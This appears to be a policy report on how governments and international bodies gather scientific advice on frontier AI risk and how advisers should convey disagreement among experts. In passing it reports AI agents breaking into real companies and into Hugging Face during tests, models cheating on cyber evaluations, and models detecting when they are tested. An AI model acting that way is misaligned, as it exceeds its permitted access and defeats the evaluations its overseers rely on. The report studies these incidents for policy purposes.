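A signature count shows how many people were willing to sign a particular text by a particular date. The reported count for the scientists' letter varied. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* gave more than 200 signatures on the first day, dpa-AFX gave 463, and the Greek outlet InfoCom found 499 six days later.

The count does not show how many experts disagree, because nobody knows how many scientists read the letter and decided against signing it. The employees' petition is slightly easier to judge, because Andrew Trask compared the number of names with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz published the results.

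| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The 90% of Anthropic's staff who did not sign the petition did not necessarily oppose it. Some may never have seen it, and many do jobs that give them no special knowledge of AI risk. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff. Differences in signing rates between companies may reflect what employees believe, how hard the organisers sought signatures at each one, or how safe people felt about signing.

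Signatories also influence one another and read the same news, so 400 signatures are much weaker evidence than 400 independent judgements. If *n* people make equally reliable estimates, and their errors have a correlation of *r* (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), their average is as reliable as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of just 0.1, 463 people are equivalent to about 9.8 independent ones (463 ÷ 47.2), and 200 people to about 9.6. The extra 263 names add almost nothing to reliability, although they may add a good deal of political pressure.

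Organisers can collect more signatures by making the text vaguer. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the petition's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that it was ambiguous but thought the number of signatures justified it. A minister can act on vague agreement that tools are needed, but would have to ask the signatories again before deciding when to use them.

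A letter is probably most useful to a minister as a list of people to call. In ten minutes, Rivest or Carmela Troncoso, a security researcher who also signed, could tell the minister which containment measures they think would work and how confident they are.

### What outsiders cannot see

Researchers at universities can learn different things about a model depending on how much of it they can reach.

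| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The public product, or a paid connection to the model | Asking questions, counting errors and trying jailbreaks |
| Permission to train the model further | Testing how easily its safeguards wear off |
| The model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training | Studying how it works inside, and repeating an experiment years later |
| The company's own records | Checking training data, unpublished tests and what agents did |

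Most academics have only the first kind of access to the best closed models. They can get the weights of open models, but these are usually some months behind the frontier. Company records are the hardest to obtain, and they were essential in 2026. According to InfoCom, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies, and two of the victims learned about it from Anthropic. No university could have done that search. Outsiders can sometimes detect an attack themselves, but only if they are the target. Hugging Face detected one days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, according to Fortune (2026).

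Academic researchers are also limited by computing power. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 article in *Science*, that companies' share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. An academic who suspects that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive would ideally train one large model with it and one without. Few universities could afford to train even one, so the academic has to use small models and hope that large ones behave the same way.

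Companies also set the rules for research on their models. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, that terms meant to stop misuse also discourage honest testing, because researchers who try to make a model misbehave may lose their accounts or face legal action. Some companies give researchers special access, but they choose who gets it. Companies can also withdraw a model during a study. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model used in about 100 papers. After researchers complained, it kept the model available to them.

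Company employees have the access that academics lack, but may not be free to talk. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except their employers. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal. More than two years later, MPs listed weak whistleblower protection as one of ten gaps in British safeguards.

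Finally, peer review is slow. Researchers usually submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in May, hear the decision in September and present their work in December. At the pace that METR reported in November 2026, the length of the tasks that models can complete would more than double between submission and decision. Most authors avoid the delay by putting a draft online first. Officials then get the result quickly, but without the independent check that non-specialists most need.

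### Experts with a financial stake

Many of the people who know most about frontier models are paid by the companies that build them. Ahmed and his colleagues found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies also recruit their critics. Kolter, who helped expose a weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and chairs its safety committee. He may do more good there than he could outside, but a minister can no longer treat him as an independent source on OpenAI.

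A financial stake in AI does not predict what someone will say about its risks. Amodei is paid by the AI industry and has called for it to slow down. LeCun, who is much less worried, has founded a company to develop an alternative to large language models. Michael Osborne warned about AI competition while co-owning an AI business. Asking each expert about their interests therefore makes more sense than assuming that everyone with a stake plays down the risks.

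Matt Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic show how hard it is for officials to manage such interests. In a letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before letting him chair ARIA while working for Anthropic, and what would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information he saw at ARIA. He resigned from ARIA three days later, saying he did not want his new role to become a distraction.

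The business department had already reviewed the arrangement and approved safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Clifford was to step back from any ARIA business that might create a conflict. ARIA also buys Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic said he had no part in talks about those purchases and could not see them. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

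Recusal works well when a conflict concerns one contract, but less well when the chair of a research funder works for a company with an interest in much of the field. If ARIA backed a rival way of building AI, for example, Anthropic might be affected without being named in any of the papers.

On the day Clifford resigned, Byrne sent six further questions to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked when Clifford had told the department about the job, whether it would publish its assessment, and whether it would review the rules on moving between senior public posts and technology companies. He asked for a reply by 11 September, and Onwurah asked for one to her letter by the 18th. No government reply to either letter appears to be public. Clifford agreed to stay at ARIA until 6 November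 while the department looked for a successor, so the conflict that made him resign continued for another two months.

### Would public computing or protected access help?

Public computing helps with some research. In July 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, which academics can use to run and study open-weight models. But its users have to share those chips, and xAI had around 200,000 at its Memphis site that year. Even unlimited public computing would not let researchers see inside a closed model or read a company's records.

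Longpre and his colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" to protect researchers against bans and lawsuits. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. An independent body, such as a university, could decide who qualifies, so that a company could not shut out its critics. Computer security offers a partial precedent, because the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith research. A safe harbour would make jailbreak testing less risky for academics, but it would not oblige companies to show them anything they can't already see.

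A legal right of access would go further, but experience with social media suggests that it works only if it is enforced. The EU's Digital Services Act gives qualified researchers a right to certain data from large platforms. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its obstruction of researchers, and fined it €120 million two years later. If an AI company resisted for that long, its model would be obsolete before outside researchers could study it.

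## How do other governments and international bodies use scientists?

Other governments and international bodies use scientists mainly to review other people's evidence. The most thorough review is the International AI Safety Report, whose chair has the final say over its text. The United Nations has its own scientific panel, and researchers from rival countries met in Singapore to agree on what to study next. The White House has commissioned a report on AI risk from a council made up largely of technology executives. The European Union has gone further by giving its scientists the legal role of alerting the European Commission to a dangerous model.

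### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how people could reduce the danger. Britain commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio after the Bletchley summit. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which date from the first edition, the work goes like this:

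1. Bengio, as chair, decides what the report will cover. He chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers, whose names are public.
2. The writers draft the report from existing research. Some of it has not been through peer review, because the field moves too fast, but they may cite only high-quality sources.
3. An expert advisory panel, whose members governments nominate, meets at least twice and comments on drafts. A secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the changes.
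4. Bengio and the secretariat try to get the panel to agree. If it cannot, he decides.
5. The panel sees a nearly final version. Members who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

The writers must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. They must also stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations.

In July 2025 the panel had places for 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Australia and the Philippines had not yet filled theirs. Canada had nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and India had nominated the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran. But the American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and several other countries had sent officials or company executives. By then Chris Johnson,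 the chief scientific adviser at DSIT, had replaced Dame Angela McLean as the British member.

A lawyer is not well placed to judge whether an experiment supports a claim about a model. But panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and an official may do that better than a professor whom ministers have never met.

AISI hosts the secretariat, and the UK government (2025) agreed with the other countries to keep providing it until they find a suitable international home for it. The secretariat advises Bengio, who makes the final choice of writers, so part of one government influences who reviews the evidence for thirty governments. The writers' names are published, so anyone can check whether the selection favours Britain.

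### What the 2026 edition found

More than 100 experts worked on the second full edition, which came out on 3 February 2026. Some of its findings are already out of date, mostly because AI has improved too quickly for a yearly report to stay current.

| Subject | Finding in February 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks | Agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier | METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November, though for success only half the time |
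| Cyber-attacks | In one competition, AI systems found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Two OpenAI models broke AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy |
| Biological weapons | Several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help novices | Researchers in Singapore warned in July that people could still consistently get around such safeguards |
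| Testing | Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use | All five models that AISI checked in July had cheated on cyber tasks |
| Open-weight models | They were less than a year behind the best closed models | The Singapore researchers put the gap at 3 to 12 months |

Bengio discussed the report at a public session on 20 February with Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had advised its writers. Asked what had changed most since 2025, he named the growing independence of AI agents, five months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he explained that people check what a chatbot tells them before they use it, but see much less of what an agent does because it may work for hours or days with passwords and internet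 access.

The report's writers published two short updates between editions, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. These help, but an official would still do better to use the report to learn which risks have good evidence behind them, and to ask AISI for the latest numbers.

The ban on recommendations also has a drawback. Bengio and Nelson both saw a gap between the evidence and a minister's decision. They suggested that scientists could fill it by setting out several policies and the likely effects of each, without picking one. For example, a minister who reads that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove still has to decide whether to restrict the models, pay for better defences or accept the risk. Scientists could say a good deal about what each choice would achieve, but they could also steer the minister by leaving a policy off the list.

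### How the climate panel does it

Bengio has said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988, inspired his report. Its reports differ from his mainly in who controls the final wording. Climate scientists write a long report and a short summary for policymakers, and government delegates must then agree to every line of the summary. The scientists attend and can reject changes that contradict the full report.

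A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists, though it may still try. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

Governments can also remove findings they dislike. In 2014, delegates meeting in Berlin cut several figures from the summary of a climate report. The figures grouped countries' greenhouse gas emissions by national income, and some governments feared that others would use them against them in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

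The IPCC is also slow. It chose the scientists who would write its last big report on the physical science of climate in April 2018, and published the report in August 2021. In between, the 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 review comments. At the same pace, a report on AI started in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, would have come out in July 2026. This pace works for climate science because the physics of the atmosphere does not change while the scientists write.

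Under Bengio's rules, governments cannot block a sentence and do not have to endorse it. The United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but, as Bengio confirmed to TIME, declined to back it. Under the IPCC's procedure, it could have delayed or weakened the summary. Instead, the report came out before the February summit in Delhi without the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

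For frontier AI this is probably the better choice, since a strong report that arrives years late would be of little use. But the report then depends heavily on one person. Bengio has firm public views about AI risk, and in October 2026 he signed the scientists' letter that accused AI companies of lax security. A government that dislikes the findings can easily blame him. His best protection is the panel members' right to publish their dissent, which lets readers see whether any of them had a serious objection.

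### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can have the same nationality or employer.

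The panel's main task is to write a yearly report summarising research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Like the International AI Safety Report, it should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The panel can also publish short papers on particular subjects. Its first yearly report was due at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

The General Assembly approved the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers. China voted in favour. Unlike Bengio's report, the panel has a mandate from most of the world, including many poorer countries that were not at Bletchley.

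The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, which was probably necessary to get so many votes. The limit is awkward for frontier models because the same model can find weaknesses in a hospital's network and in an army's, and the panel can describe only the first danger.

Governments do not edit the panel's text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have given them more say. A council would review the yearly report and could add dissenting footnotes. It could also change the wording by a two-thirds majority, and would approve the final version by the same majority if it could not reach consensus. Unlike at the IPCC, no single country could block a sentence, and governments would still have some reason to feel that the report was theirs. But a two-thirds majority can be wrong about science, and the voting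 rule would let it remove an inconvenient finding.

### What rivals agreed in Singapore

Singapore has no frontier AI developer of its own. In the February session, Teo compared this to its position in aviation. Singapore does not build airliners, but it has a busy airport, so it has to care how others build and maintain them. It also has good relations with both the United States and China, which makes it a convenient place for scientists from the two countries to meet.

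On 18 and 19 May 2026 Singapore held its second international conference on AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out of it in July. Casper and Mindermann led the writing with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The national AI institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea also took part. The list of contributors includes nobody from the American government, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

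The contributors divided the research into four areas. Three were already in the 2025 version: measuring risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. The fourth, how society can withstand failures and attacks when they happen, is new as a separate area. The contributors added it because incidents had become so common that prevention alone was not enough.

Some of the priorities are quite specific:

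- **Tests that a model cannot fool.** Researchers need tests that still work when a model notices them and hides what it can do.
- **Safeguards that survive release.** For open-weight models, removing dangerous material from the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to undo.
- **Checks on AI that supervises AI.** Developers increasingly use models to oversee other models, including in safety tests, and people may not be able to tell whether the supervision works.
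- **Faster repairs.** New models had increased the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, so defenders need tools to fix them more quickly.

The Consensus also distinguishes problems that need more research from problems that need more effort. For example, scientists already know a fair amount about how to keep child sexual abuse images out of training data and how to detect them, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt the methods. Casper and his colleagues wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A minister could use this distinction, since funding more studies will not help much where companies ignore the existing ones.

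Rivals could agree on all this partly because they gave up little by doing so. An American company loses nothing if a Chinese one gets better at stopping its agents from deleting customers' files. The contributors excluded sensitive intellectual property, and they spoke as individuals, so they did not commit their employers or governments to anything. They called the result a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It is also much easier to agree that a question deserves study than to agree on the answer. For example, optimists and pessimists about loss of control can both want better tests for it.

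A minister who sees several international bodies reach the same conclusion should check who is on them. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sat on the Singapore steering committee and is a member of the UN panel. Stephen Clare, who also contributed in Singapore, works on the Safety Report. This overlap saves time and keeps terms consistent, but it means that matching findings from these bodies are not independent confirmations.

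### The EU's formal alert

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. The European Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI companies. They help the Commission's AI Office develop tests and decide which models are powerful enough to need stricter rules.

They can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a particular model. Under the Act, an alert works like this:

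1. The panel has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it is capable enough to count as a model with "systemic risk". Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing them for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.
2. It sends the AI Office its reasons, the relevant facts and a contact at the company.
3. The Commission decides whether to act. It has to inform the European AI Board, a committee of representatives from the member states, before it uses its powers.
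4. It can then demand documents from the company and test the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It may appoint members of the panel to help.
5. If the tests reveal a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

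The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the panel has sent an alert.

Britain has no equivalent. AISI can warn the Prime Minister about a model, as its directors warned him about AI in general in November, but no law made for the purpose would let him order the developer to hand over its records. It would also have been clearer where to send the scientists' letter in the EU, where a similar warning from the panel would go to officials who can compel a company to answer.

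The third step is the weak point, because the Act lets the Commission act on an alert but does not oblige it to. If the Commission feared a trade dispute with the United States, for example, it could do nothing, though that would be harder to defend if the panel's reasons later became public. The panel's members also have less direct evidence than AISI's staff, because they are outside experts and do not run a laboratory that tests each new model before release. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but they first need grounds for suspicion, which may have to come from published research or an incident that has already happened.

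### The White House asks its science council

The American president has had outside science advisers for decades, currently the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). On 15 October 2026 the White House AI task force, which Donald Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting and commissioned a report on AI risk from PCAST.

The report is to cover three subjects:

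- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biological security and research that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- "model control and accountability", which presumably includes agents that escape their tests

Semafor received the announcement before other outlets and reported it in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The White House then released its own account, which added that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The syndicated story in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* was based on that account. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) combined the reports by Semafor and Bloomberg with a television interview given the next day by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the task force. Almost everything the public knows about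 the report therefore comes from the administration.

The deadline is less definite than some headlines suggested. The task force has 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the meeting. The White House does not appear to have set a separate date for the council's report. The task force's work could also continue beyond the 120 days, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

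Trump named the first 13 members of his science and technology advisory council in March 2026, and it can have up to 24. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. The only academic among the 13 was John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics. Under Joe Biden, 20 of the council's 30 members belonged to the national academies of science, engineering or medicine, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. That title is slightly unfair, since Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems both have doctorates from MIT. None of the 13 is known mainly for research on AI safety.

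Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council advises on. The problem is acute on this subject because Meta, Nvidia and Google all signed the voluntary safety agreement that the task force is putting into practice, and a strict finding on accountability could cost them money.

Clayton said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the council, would lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. A month earlier, Sacks had said of public fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He may be right about some of those fears, but it is unusual for a study of risks to be led by someone who recently said the public worries too much about them.

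The choice has some merit. Executives know what their companies are building, and the council can consult outside scientists. Trump has also dismissed warnings from people he regards as alarmists. If Sacks and Huang told him that some kind of model was too dangerous to release, he would be much more likely to believe them than to believe 400 professors. But if they report that the dangers are modest, they will persuade few people who don't already think so.

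The administration is acting before the report is finished. On 3 December, members of the task force met six companies, which agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The standards are due 12 days before the task force's time runs out, so the companies may settle them before the council has said which risks matter most.

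The American government does employ scientists who test frontier models. They work at AISI's counterpart in the Department of Commerce, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The council can ask them for evidence, but the task force did not ask them to write the report. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Burnham's decision to move AISI to the Cabinet Office raises a similar worry, although he announced it openly and Parliament can question ministers about it.

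### The bodies compared

A British minister can draw on most of these bodies as well as on McLean and AISI. AISI is the only one that regularly tests new models, and only the EU's panel has a formal route to legal action.

| Body | Who appoints the scientists | Access to models | Publication | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK chief scientific adviser | British government | None of her own | Some papers and scenarios; much advice is private | None |
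| UK AI Security Institute | British government employs them | Voluntary, often before release | Some results | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Bengio chooses the writers; governments and international bodies nominate the panel | None of its own | Full reports and short updates | None |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None of its own | Yearly report and short papers | None |
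| Singapore Consensus | Contributors take part as individuals | None as a group, though some work for developers | Full report | None |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Through the Commission | Alerts go to the AI Office | An alert can lead the Commission to investigate and restrict a model |
| US President's council | President | No right of access, though some members run AI companies | Risk report still to come | None |

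## How should advisers report disagreement among experts?

Advisers should tell ministers what experts agree on, where they differ, what each view assumes and how good the evidence is. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a single combined probability, though easier to use, depends heavily on how an adviser calculates it. Some of the apparent disagreement also arises because experts were answering different questions.

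### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argued in *Keep it complex* (2010) that advisers too often treat everything they don't know as a measurable risk. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance.

| Kind | What people know | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The possible outcomes and their probabilities | How often one model breaks into one test network, which testers can count |
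| Uncertainty | The possible outcomes, but not their probabilities | Whether criminals will use AI to shut down a British hospital next year |
| Ambiguity | They disagree about which outcomes matter or what counts as harm | Whether it is good or bad that people confide in chatbots |
| Ignorance | Neither all the outcomes nor their probabilities | A dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for |

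One test result can involve both risk, where the probability can be estimated well, and uncertainty, where it can't. Testers have a good idea of how often GPT-6.2 Astra can break AISI's Zero Energy network, because it succeeded in all 12 runs, but its chance of breaking into a real, defended bank is uncertain. An adviser who told a minister that the model "succeeds every time" would be presenting an uncertainty as a risk.

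Ignorance is the hardest to report, since nobody can give an example in advance. Stirling's historical example is the chemicals that people believed to be harmless but that damaged the ozone layer. Advisers can still tell a minister how easy a decision would be to reverse if something unexpected happened.

Planners use the term deep uncertainty for cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on which model to use to estimate them. Loss of control over AI is an example. Some experts reason from how slowly past technologies spread, others from how training might shape an AI system's goals, and neither group accepts the other's method.

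Precise numbers can mislead even in a mature field. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave a very narrow range of uncertainty or none at all, yet their results differed by several orders of magnitude. A minister could have used the studies to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors to judge likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is how probable something is, and each phrase for it has a fixed meaning: "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Confidence is how far the authors trust a finding, given the amount and quality of the evidence and how well experts agree. It has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors normally give a likelihood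 only when their confidence is high.

An adviser's confidence in a probability matters as well as the probability itself. A sensible person would put the chance of heads in a coin toss at 50%, and would give the same chance of winning to either of two chess players they knew nothing about. Seeing the players' past results could move the chess estimate to 90%, while nothing is likely to move the coin estimate. A minister who hears "50%, low confidence" therefore knows that research might be worth paying for.

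British statements about AI have often left out how likely an outcome is, how good the evidence is, or both. In their November letter to Andy Burnham about AI outrunning human control, AISI's directors said they were "highly uncertain". A reader cannot tell whether they meant a 5% chance based on good evidence or a 50% chance based on poor evidence. GO-Science's 2023 conclusion that it could not rule out an existential threat was unclear in the same way.

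Smith and Stern (2011), writing about climate policy, argue that scientists should discuss the different kinds of uncertainty with policymakers instead of just delivering results. Such a discussion would help because Burnham could have asked the directors for a number, or why they would not give one.

### What experts think about AI catastrophe

Surveys of experts since 2022 have produced figures from 0.3% to 62%, mostly because the questions covered different events and dates. A median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and a mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are.

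| Who answered | Event caused by AI | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| MIT survey, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | Mean over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
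| Longitudinal panel, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Longitudinal panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |

The MIT survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers the most kinds of risk. In it, 272 experts in 37 countries divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

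A "catastrophe" in this survey could be purely financial. Saeri's team raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm that "could kill millions", without mentioning money at that point. Semafor was more careful and listed deaths, losses and harm to civilisation. A minister who read only the Axios article might prepare for mass casualties, even though many of the experts could have been thinking of fraud.

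It would also be wrong to combine the risks as if they were independent, because they overlap and have common causes. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate that chance for these risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) tried to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Both groups had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts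 gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

This counts in the AI experts' favour on AI progress. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. Both groups also expected cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general.

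The institute now runs a panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which started with 339 experts. Asking the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell a real change of mind from a change in who answered. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. An adviser who collects only best guesses would miss much of that uncertainty. The panel may be underestimating AI. In 2025 its experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040, and AI solved one the next year.

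The most useful forecasts of catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* are conditional on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts could agree completely about the dangers of any given AI and still give very different overall probabilities of catastrophe because they expect different rates of progress.

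### Who answered, and what were they asked?

Small changes in wording can matter more than expertise. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similar, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked specifically about this happening because people could not control AI, the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because the second outcome is included in the first and so cannot be more likely. In the researchers' combined forecasts, machines also had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to do every job until 2116.

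People also make errors when they repeat a forecast. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of the longitudinal panel, at first reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, but later corrected this. Experts had been asked to predict how their fellow panellists would later describe the progress, not how likely rapid progress was.

Individual experts' public statements are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An adviser who averaged the two would get 60%, a number with no clear meaning. Before comparing the estimates, the adviser should ask Irving what period his covers and ask Williams how likely he thinks regulation or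 a coordinated slowdown is.

Survey results also depend on who takes part. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Only 20% of the 826 direct invitations they tracked led to a completed survey. The team acknowledges that people worried about AI were probably more willing to spend time on the survey. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. The experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranged from staff of the British and South Korean AI institutes to risk managers at financial firms.

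An average of experts' estimates leaves out those who refuse to give one. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to estimate it. Advisers should tell ministers about the third group too, because its members may best understand how weak the evidence is.

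An official might ask a chatbot to avoid dealing with disagreement among experts. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls, so the official would wrongly believe that experts agree.

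### Five advisers and three averages

Suppose five advisers estimate the chance of a severe AI-enabled attack on Britain within ten years, and their answers are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. These figures are invented, but the real AI researchers were just as divided. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine them:

1. **The mean.** Add the estimates and divide by five: 76.1 ÷ 5 = 15.2%.
2. **The median.** Take the middle one: 5%.
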